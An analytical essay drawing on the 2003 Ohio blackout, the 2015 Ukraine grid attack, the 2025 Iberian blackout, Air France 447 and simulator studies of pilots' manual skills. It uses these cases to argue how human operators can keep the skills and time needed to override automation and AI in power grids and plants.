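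FirstEnergy, the electricity company that served Cleveland and Akron, lost its alarm software shortly after 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the program stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The operators had no way of knowing, because the system did not alert them when its alarms failed. Most of the control system still collected accurate readings, which the operators could have checked by hand, screen by screen, if they had known they needed to.

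The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who started work on the servers without telling the control room. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on the paper charts drew flat lines. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, saw that every process was running, and believed they had fixed the fault. The alarms were still frozen, but the IT staff did not ask the operators whether they were working.

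Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three of its main transmission lines. Each touched a tree that had grown too tall, even though each was within its emergency limit. The first was carrying only 44% of that limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, should have provided a second check. Its software for predicting overloads was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic timer to fix a data problem, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the timer was off, but a second data problem, a wrong entry for a different power line, then kept the program from reaching a solution. Lawmakers who rely on a second layer of oversight should probably ask how anyone would find out if it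 stopped working.

### What callers told the operators

The operators did receive warnings, by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP) was a neighbouring utility, and PJM was the regional coordinator on AEP's side.

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | A line the two companies shared had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | They had seen nothing at their end |
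| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the trip | They had no alarms, so they saw no problem |
| About 15:35 | Two power plants and FirstEnergy's Pennsylvania control centre | Voltage spikes and activated fault recorders | Something was wrong, but probably on someone else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO | One line would overload if a second one failed | They did not know that the second line had failed four minutes earlier |
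| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | A tree had touched a line, but the crew named the wrong line | Power was still flowing on the line the crew had named |
| 15:56 | PJM | The shared line was out and another, Sammis–Star, was dangerously overloaded | They could not confirm the overload and thought AEP had lost major equipment |

It is tempting to conclude that the operators were careless. But an operator who trusts the alarms has a fairly good reason to doubt a caller. Suppose a call like AEP's is nine times as likely when a line has tripped as when none has, and that the operator starts with no opinion. After *n* independent calls, while the alarms stay silent, the odds that a line has tripped are

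*odds = 9ⁿ × s*

where *s* is the chance that the alarms would stay silent despite a real trip. If the operator believes that the alarms catch 99 trips in 100, *s* is 0.01, and one call leaves only about an 8% chance that the trip was real. If the operator also allows a 10% chance that the whole alarm system is dead, the figure rises to about 50%. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, so that possibility deserved some weight.

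By the same calculation, three independent calls would raise the probability of a real trip to 88%, even for someone who fully trusted the alarms. But the operators rarely shared what they heard, and three people who each took one call without comparing notes would each put the probability at only 8%. At FirstEnergy, the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operator. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the control room had no wall map of the grid that might have helped them see a pattern in several odd reports.

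At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." They discussed restarting the whole control system, which later proved to be the only cure. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. Plant operators whose AI misbehaves during an emergency could face the same choice if switching it off also takes away the displays they need to run the plant.

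### What cutting off customers could have done

Operators can relieve overloaded lines by load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting some customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts (MW) around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 would have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy was supplying about 12,080 MW that afternoon, so this would have disconnected roughly one-eighth of its load. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, so counting only megawatts, shedding 1,500 MW was worthwhile if the chance of the larger blackout otherwise exceeded 2.4%.

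A smaller load cut might have been enough earlier. The investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 15:41, and the results indicated that load shedding at that stage would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. The line shared with AEP might still have tripped, because it was already hitting a tree. After that, the required cut grew quickly as smaller lines failed.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load and, under the industry's rules, the responsibility to do so. Sammis–Star was lost an hour after the first main line, but the shift supervisor did not tell a manager that they seemed to be losing the system until about 15:45, when 21 minutes of that hour remained. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few loads by remote control and had no automatic load shedding. Its emergency plan was mainly for power shortages and relied on calling out staff to switch groups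 of customers off in turn. By the time the operators understood the emergency, it might have been too late to make a cut of that size, even if they had decided on one immediately.

They were also unprepared to make decisions in an emergency. They held certificates from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the rules, but these covered little about emergencies. They had learned the job in normal conditions, had never experienced a major disturbance, and had no simulator training.

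After 16:05:57, each failure overloaded more equipment, which then disconnected itself. Engineers call this a cascade, and the Task Force considers it impossible for people to stop one once it has started. This cascade shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants in seven minutes. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

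### Ukraine, 23 December 2015: closing the breakers by hand

In Ukraine the fault was obvious, but regaining control was difficult. Shortly before sunset, hackers logged in remotely to workstations at an electricity distribution company in the west of the country. They used the operators' own control screens to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid, one by one, according to Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016). They then did the same at two more companies. The attack cut off power to more than 225,000 customers, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

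One of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats. Booz Allen says the whole outage lasted six hours.

The companies could not simply regain control of their screens, because the attackers had also corrupted firmware, the built-in software that control equipment needs to run. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in the NATO-accredited research centre's legal database, reports that staff instead worked by hand at the substations and that the control centre switched from automatic to manual operation.

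Closing a breaker on site requires controls that work without the control centre. The person operating it has to be qualified to work near high voltage and has to check that closing it will not energise a damaged line or one that a colleague is repairing. Somebody at the control centre also has to decide the order for closing the breakers, since reconnecting too many customers at once can overload the network. That person needs a telephone or radio and an accurate diagram of the grid, on paper if the computers cannot be trusted.

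The company also needs enough people. If a crew takes 45 minutes to reach and restore one substation, it can restore four in three hours, so 30 substations require eight crews. A company that had saved money by keeping only three crews would need seven and a half hours. These figures are invented. The US account of the attack relies on interviews with company staff and is much less detailed than the Ohio investigation, but Kyivoblenergo could clearly get people to its substations quickly.

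The companies restored power the same day, but not full automation. ICS-CERT first described the attack to its members in an alert of 12 February 2016, and a later update stated that all the affected companies were still running under "constrained operations". They had therefore worked without some of their normal systems for at least seven weeks, which requires far more labour than the first evening did. Keeping one person on duty at each of 30 substations, day and night, would take about 126 employees working 40 hours a week (30 × 168 ÷ 40). The Ukrainian companies may not have staffed every site, but a company planning to run for weeks without automation should do this calculation in advance.

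A more automated grid would probably still have the equipment to recover in the same way, because maintenance crews need to operate breakers on site anyway. It is less certain that enough trained staff would be available. Remote control saves money mainly because a company no longer has to keep people near its substations, and an AI that planned the switching would also deprive control-room staff of the practice they get from doing it. On the day of the Ohio blackout, FirstEnergy began sending people to substations at 15:48, and the cascade started 18 minutes later.

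The Ukrainian crews also had a large advantage because the rest of the national grid was still running, which let them reconnect their customers to a live supply. A country that loses its whole grid has to restart power stations first.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: from minutes to seconds

The first blackout in continental Europe caused by a cascade of excessive voltage cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. They published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports their conclusion that many factors, including weak voltage control, combined to cause the collapse.

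Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lines that carry little power tend to produce it and raise the voltage. Generators can absorb it and lower the voltage, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when they need them. Most conventional power stations in Spain were supposed to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Wind and solar plants instead absorbed a fixed proportion of whatever power they were producing:

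*Q = k × P*

Here *P* is the plant's useful output, *Q* is the reactive power it absorbs, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 0.2, a solar plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. When it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. If it disconnects, it absorbs nothing, so the voltage rises further and may cause the next plant to disconnect.

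The table follows the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the panel's findings. The times of the oscillations come from *2025-April-28*, a chronology on a Spanish university's website. The last column is a judgement about what people could have done at each stage.

| Time | What happened | Time for people to act |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage begins to vary significantly | About two hours |
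| 12:03–12:07 and 12:19–12:21 | Power and frequency swing back and forth; Spanish and French operators damp the swings | Minutes, which they used |
| 12:21–12:32 | Operators have a last chance to prepare for high voltage | About 11 minutes |
| 12:32 | Voltage rises quickly, with about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected | Less than a minute before the first large trip |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips in Granada | 19 seconds before the next large trip |
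| 12:33:16–12:33:17 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz, then 928 MW across five provinces | A second or two |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe's grid | None |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | None |

The lines abroad were lost 24 seconds after the loss in Granada. The voltage in Spain stayed above 110% of its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the full report. This did not count as a voltage violation under Europe's rules for classifying incidents, which require more than 30 seconds.

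Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Over a four-hour morning, that is about one every two and a half minutes. Software that checks the grid's condition typically runs every five or ten minutes, so operators could make two to four changes before they saw an assessment of the first. EPRI warns that so much switching can impair operators' understanding of the system and have unexpected consequences.

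The measures damped the swings but also reduced the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, which seems to have mattered. While the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, which they needed a few minutes later and had to reconnect by hand. Power Magazine, an industry publication, summarises the finding as operators needing more time to decide than they had.

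The companies involved disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, argued that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain power stations were required to provide. EPRI observed that the number of large power stations online with voltage control was the lowest in recent years, which suggests poor planning. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for EPRI's review, so neither account is independent. Red Eléctrica and EPRI agree, however, that the grid relied on equipment that could not respond to rapid changes in voltage. The European panel, whose leaders came from unaffected countries, found the same, and also that some generators had not met the requirements for voltage support.

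More inertia, which comes from heavy spinning machines and slows changes in frequency, would not have given the operators enough time either. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. The problem was voltage, and solving it required equipment that controlled voltage.

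After the collapse, operators again had time to act. They had to carry out a black start, which means starting some power stations without supply from the grid, using each to energise a small area, and joining these areas together. Spain had eight such areas running by 15:30, three hours after the blackout, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Nobody could have stopped the collapse at 12:33:17, but human skill affected how long the blackout lasted.

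### Automatic protection for the seconds, people for the rest

The times above are a strong reason to leave the fastest responses to automatic equipment. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when its readings suggest a fault, can act in less than a tenth of a second, before a person could finish reading the first alarm. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses for failures that develop this quickly, and the 2003 blackout is some evidence that they work. Parts of the north-eastern grid that had enough generation and fast automatic load shedding stabilised after separating from the rest.

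People can then make the decisions that allow minutes or hours. These included how many power stations to keep online and how many reactors to hold ready on the morning of the Spanish blackout, and whether to cut power to part of Cleveland at 15:30 in the Ohio emergency. People also decide how to restart a grid, since no two collapses leave the same equipment working.

The automatic equipment should also be simple because that makes it easier to test. A relay that compares a few readings with fixed settings responds the same way to the same readings every time, and an engineer can test it with any combination of them. If the relay is also separate from the AI that runs the grid, an error in the AI or an intruder who controls it cannot easily disable the protection. A second AI might respond as fast as a relay and take more into account, but it would be harder to test and would not provide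 an independent check on the first if both used the same data.

In both blackouts, though, automatic protection also spread the damage. Many of the relays that disconnected lines in 2003 were responding to overloads, not faults. They were set to detect faults far beyond their own lines, as a backup for other relays. The low voltages and high currents of the cascade looked like a distant short circuit, so the relays disconnected lines that were still working. The Task Force found that this sped up the cascade and left operators less time to try to contain it.

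In Spain, protective devices disconnected generators to shield them from high voltage. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the generators that remained. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so the margin for error was small. ENTSO-E also reports that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. A relay can therefore work exactly as set and still make matters worse if the person who chose its settings considered only the equipment next to it.

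Automatic load shedding can also fail in an emergency it wasn't designed for. In Spain and Portugal it operated as intended when the frequency fell, disconnecting customers to match the lost generation. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel concluded that load shedding could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage, and EPRI notes that it can make overvoltage worse. Load shedding might have prevented the blackout in Ohio, where the lines were overloaded and the voltage was low.

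The obvious improvement is to have reactors connect automatically when the voltage rises. EPRI describes this as effective but not widely used in Spain. According to the energy news site Enlit World, the European panel recommended studying the question in detail and considering a common approach where appropriate. That is rather cautious given what happened, although hasty automation could create new problems. For example, if all the reactors connected at once, they could push the voltage too low.

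Dividing the work by speed also does not separate it completely, because the slow decisions determine how much time is left for the fast ones. Spain's operators had two hours to act at 10:30 and less than a minute at 12:32. AI could help people use the earlier period better, for example by predicting a voltage problem sooner than the advisory tools already in control rooms. It could also make the later period worse. An owner who uses AI to run lines and generators closer to their limits gets more out of the same equipment on a normal day, but leaves less margin to absorb a fault before it does harm.

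A rule that requires a human override could therefore also require a reserve of time in which to use it. If a control room's drills show that its staff take 12 minutes to notice a fault, understand it and reconnect the reactors, the AI should not be allowed to run the grid in a state where it could collapse in five. The company would have to pay for extra generation and run the grid less efficiently. Where no affordable reserve gives staff enough time to prevent a failure, they have no override for it, and the safety case has to rely on automatic protection.

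### Training people for an event they may never see

Major blackouts are so rare that many operators work for decades without restoring a grid. After the 2003 blackout, North America tried to replace the missing experience with training. In February 2004, NERC told grid companies to give their operators at least five days of emergency training and drills a year, using realistic simulations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force urged governments to make the voluntary reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. The US Congress provided for this in 2005.

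Operators who control the main grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which requires passing an examination and lasts three years. Under the rules of the early 2020s, a transmission operator could keep the certificate by completing 140 hours of continuing education in that period, and a reliability coordinator, who oversees a whole region, by completing 200. For either role, at least 30 of those hours had to involve simulation. A transmission operator therefore needed an average of about 47 hours a year, including at least ten of simulation.

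Separate standards cover restoration. The versions that took effect in 2019, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, require transmission companies to train their control-room operators in restoration every year. The training covers the restoration plan, the order of priorities, how to build a path from a power station that can start on its own to one that cannot, and how to join separate areas. Each reliability coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year, and must invite every transmission company in its plan to take part at least once every two years. Transmission companies must test the power stations they rely on for a black start at least once every three years.

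These rules are much stronger than what FirstEnergy's operators had. Europe still has no common requirement for simulator training or certification, according to EPRI, and standards vary by country. Spanish operators may still be just as well prepared as American ones.

However, the North American rules mostly concern the control room. Field staff whose restoration duties fall outside their normal work must receive at least two hours of restoration training every two years. Local distribution companies, the kind of company whose crews restored power in Ukraine, have to provide this training only if a transmission company's restoration plan gives them a role.

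The rules also emphasise hours and attendance more than results. An operator can attend every drill without ever restoring a section of grid alone, and the person who does the switching in one year's exercise may only watch in the next. Most drills begin after the lights have gone out, when everyone already knows something is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators needed practice at an earlier stage, when the alarms were silent and a neighbouring company was on the telephone.

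## Airline pilots: manual flying after years of automation

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for longer than almost any other profession, and researchers have tested how well they fly without it. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates automation is in use for 90% of flight time. Pilots hold licences, take regular checks and train in realistic simulators. If they still lose skills they need, operators with less training probably do too.

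### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, close to the upper limit of the conditions in which it could fly. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. In a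 stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

The copilot at the controls moved his stick almost fully from side to side to keep the wings level, and also pulled the nose up. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. The other copilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings and read out warning messages. He asked his colleague several times to descend. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

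Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. All three speed displays agreed again about 15 seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft was already leaving the range in which it could fly. It peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

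When the captain returned, about 97 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. BEA considers it was doubtless too late to recover by then. The stall warning had also become misleading, because the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, silencing it. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

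### Lack of practice or confusion?

Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator a few months earlier, but with different symptoms. BEA attributes the abrupt first movements of the stick partly to this lack of training and partly to shock. More hand flying near airports would not have fully prepared them, because the aircraft handles differently in thin air. Pilots have little chance to practise at high altitude on airline flights, because airlines require the autopilot to hold the height above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another.

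The crew were also confused about what had happened. The cockpit displays showed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA thinks the copilot may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust at one point and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. That belief would explain why he pulled the nose up. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, had also reappeared and at times indicated a higher nose position.

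Confusion seems to be the better explanation for what happened after the stall warning became continuous. Pushing a stick forward takes little dexterity, and pilots learn to do it in a stall during their first hours of training. A pilot who knew he was stalling would have been very unlikely to hold the nose up for most of the next minute.

Earlier incidents suggest that handling mattered more in the first seconds. BEA studied other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. But they stayed close to their flight path, and the readings came back. The A330's controls would also have kept the aircraft nearly level without any nose-up or nose-down input, at least for a while. A confused crew could therefore survive if they did not disturb the aircraft while they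 worked out what was wrong.

The two problems also made each other worse. A pilot struggling to level the wings has less attention left to diagnose what is wrong, and until he does, he does not know which way to move the stick. BEA concludes that the crew could not understand the situation because they had failed to control the flight path at the start.

This is a reason for other operators to have a safe holding action they can take before they know the cause of a fault. If the dosing AI at a waterworks behaves oddly, for example, the operator could switch to a fixed, cautious dose from a reference table and then investigate. The action has to suit most of the likely faults, and operators have to practise it until they can do it under stress.

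### Tests of manual flying

An accident involves only one crew, so researchers find out how common weak manual flying is by putting ordinary airline pilots in simulators and switching off the automation.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a licence check. They had to approach a runway in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down, using only the basic instruments, and then abandon the landing. An examiner rated 78% as meeting the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. A second examiner watched 16 of the flights and disagreed with the first about one.

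The pilots had flown an average of three long manual approaches in the previous month, though some had flown none and others ten. Those with more recent practice tended to fly better, and particularly to control their speed better. Hours flown in less automated aircraft earlier in their careers mattered less. However, pilots who fly well may choose to fly by hand more often, so the link does not prove that practice improved their flying.

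In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. They tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The airline assigned nearly all of them, so the sample did not consist mainly of confident volunteers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

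The captains and first officers in the study had to follow a radio beam down to the runway by hand after an autopilot failure. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) deviated by more than one dot on the cockpit scale, the limit allowed by licensing standards. The captains were also 20 years older on average than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the study could not isolate the effect of practice.

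Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these influences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, with captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than rank did, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was also a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Differences between the aircraft might still explain part of the result, but age is a less likely explanation than it was for the smaller study.

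A company should be careful about assuming that its veterans have kept their manual skills. An operator who ran a chemical plant by hand for 20 years but has not touched the valves for the last five may be less ready than a newer colleague who did so last week. Veterans may also overestimate their own skill. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Michael Gillen's research rated themselves above the level at which they flew. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes 30 airline pilots who performed five basic manoeuvres without automation, below the standard for an airline licence.

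### Thinking fades faster than handling

As well as moving the controls, pilots flying by hand have to know where they are, decide what comes next and recognise when an instrument is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested these abilities separately in 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They performed worst during the busy climb after an abandoned approach. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds during that climb by more than 10 knots.

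The 16 pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All had trained for this early in their careers, but none had practised it recently. Most could still tune the equipment and fly to a radio beacon. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Four missed a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

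Casner and his team then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally warn the pilots about them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
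| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

All the pilots noticed that the airspeed was odd, but 15 of them still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the group set off the warning between 4 and 13 times before they resolved the problem. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as the Air France copilot should have done, but only five added thrust.

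Checking the other altimeters helped, but it was often not enough. All five pilots who ignored them strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who looked at them. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

The team also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner's explanation is that pilots who stop following the flight in their heads lose the ability to do so. He told Inside Science that building and updating this mental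 picture is "flat-out intellectual work". But some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation, which could also explain the correlation.

The study had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation, so it cannot measure how much skill they lost. They also flew with a copilot who had been told not to help. An older experiment supports the main finding more directly. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their hand control, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

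The finding that hand control lasts fairly well doesn't necessarily conflict with the German studies of long-haul pilots, because the studies set different limits for error. Casner's team counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's team used the tighter licensing limit. Long-haul pilots might therefore fly less accurately but still well enough to land safely.

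This is a problem for plant operators because most of their manual work is mental. Almost anyone can type a chemical dose into a control system, but choosing the dose takes the kind of skill that faded faster in pilots. Entering settings chosen by an AI is therefore weak practice. Casner's team similarly thinks that turning off the autopilot but still following the flight director is probably not enough to keep pilots' instrument reading sharp.

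Owners should also plan for the time an operator needs to diagnose a fault before acting. The operator may see the first symptom immediately and still take too long to understand it. Better alarms would help operators notice a fault sooner but not diagnose it faster. Operators can practise diagnosis at a desk. Casner and his colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators maintain such skills, and these cost less than a full cockpit simulator and put nobody at risk. The exercises should include faults that the trainees have not seen before.

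### Advice, an audit and the 90-day rule

In January 2013, the FAA advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, in training and in service. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the agency had seen an increase in handling errors. Later that year, the FAA issued a pilot training rule meant to strengthen manual flying and monitoring, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

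Three years after the FAA gave this advice, auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them to examine its effects. They found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything.

The FAA also had little information about how well pilots monitored the automation. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they knew no way to assess it except to listen for the phrases pilots are supposed to say aloud. AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reported that the auditors made two recommendations, on monitoring and on manual flying.

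The United States has one binding minimum, which requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Gan and Gan list the rule as still in force in 2026. It is easy to check and prevents long absences, but it does not set how long pilots must fly by hand. US rules generally allow the autopilot from 500 feet after takeoff, which an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute reaches in 12 seconds.

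The Air France pilots show the limits of such a rule. Each had made at least five takeoffs and six landings in the previous three months, though not necessarily all in an A330. One of the copilots had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification valid. None of this gave him practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), also funded by the FAA, compared eight pilots who met the 90-day rule with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work and interact appeared to fade more than other knowledge. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning or communicating. The groups were small, and time away did not explain all of the decline. The study did not compare different intervals within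 the first six months, so it cannot show whether 90 days is the right limit.

The main change in Europe has been a revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. It encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, in service, but its recommendations are not mandatory. They are also more cautious than the FAA's 2022 guidance, which allows extensive manual flying in normal operations. EASA wants each airline to specify when pilots may practise, taking account of weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. Some European airlines encourage pilots to disconnect the automation, while others require them to use it except during takeoff and landing.

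EASA also advises airlines to use recorded flight data to monitor the effects of manual flying. This is sensible, but it can discourage the manual flying it is meant to support. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents commented that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the data will show them straying from the limits, and that less experienced pilots practise least. About 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. The survey is small, but it suggests that the problem the auditors found at the FAA persists inside some airlines.

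### The case for leaving the autopilot on

None of this shows that airlines should use less automation overall. The US auditors say it has contributed significantly to safety, and EASA says it makes routine flying more precise, reduces errors and leaves crews more time to monitor. Aviation became much safer as automation spread, though better engines, weather forecasts and training over the same decades also contributed. A few accidents after automation disconnected are weak evidence against using it, because it works on nearly every flight.

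Practising manual flying in service also puts passengers at risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer and ended up slightly too high. The pilot could not steady the aircraft and let the speed fall too far. He landed heavily, and the tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft before the landing and considered the pilot's manual skill inadequate.

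A rough calculation shows when such practice is worthwhile. Let *n* be the number of practice approaches a pilot flies in a year, *r* the extra chance of an accident on each, *e* the yearly chance of an emergency that requires manual flying, and *d* the amount by which practice lowers the chance of failing in that emergency. If the accidents are equally serious, practice in service reduces harm when

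*e × d > n × r*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pilot flies 36 practice approaches a year and faces such an emergency once in 1,000 years of service, and that practice lowers the chance of failure by 20 percentage points. For the practice to prevent more accidents than it causes, the extra risk on each approach must be below about 1 in 180,000. The real limit would be less strict, because a damaged tail is far less serious than a crash at sea.

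As automation improves, pilots need to take over less often, so airlines can justify less risk for practice. This adds to the problem Bainbridge described, that skills deteriorate without use. Simulator practice adds practically no risk, but it reproduces surprise poorly because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, found that the Air France 447 crew's training had followed a known scenario and had not prepared them for the shock of a real failure. Airlines probably need both simulator practice for dangerous faults and simple hand flying on real flights in good weather.

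### From the cockpit to the control room

Pilots and plant operators both have to take over from equipment that rarely fails, so the link between recent practice and performance should apply to both. But nobody can convert the requirement for pilots, three landings in 90 days, into a number of chemical doses or valve settings for plant operators.

Plant operators have an easier task than pilots in some ways. They often have more time, or can shut the process down. They can also call an engineer or take a sample, and they do not have to steer by hand while they think. Grid operators, however, may have even less time than the Air France crew had, as the collapse in Spain showed.

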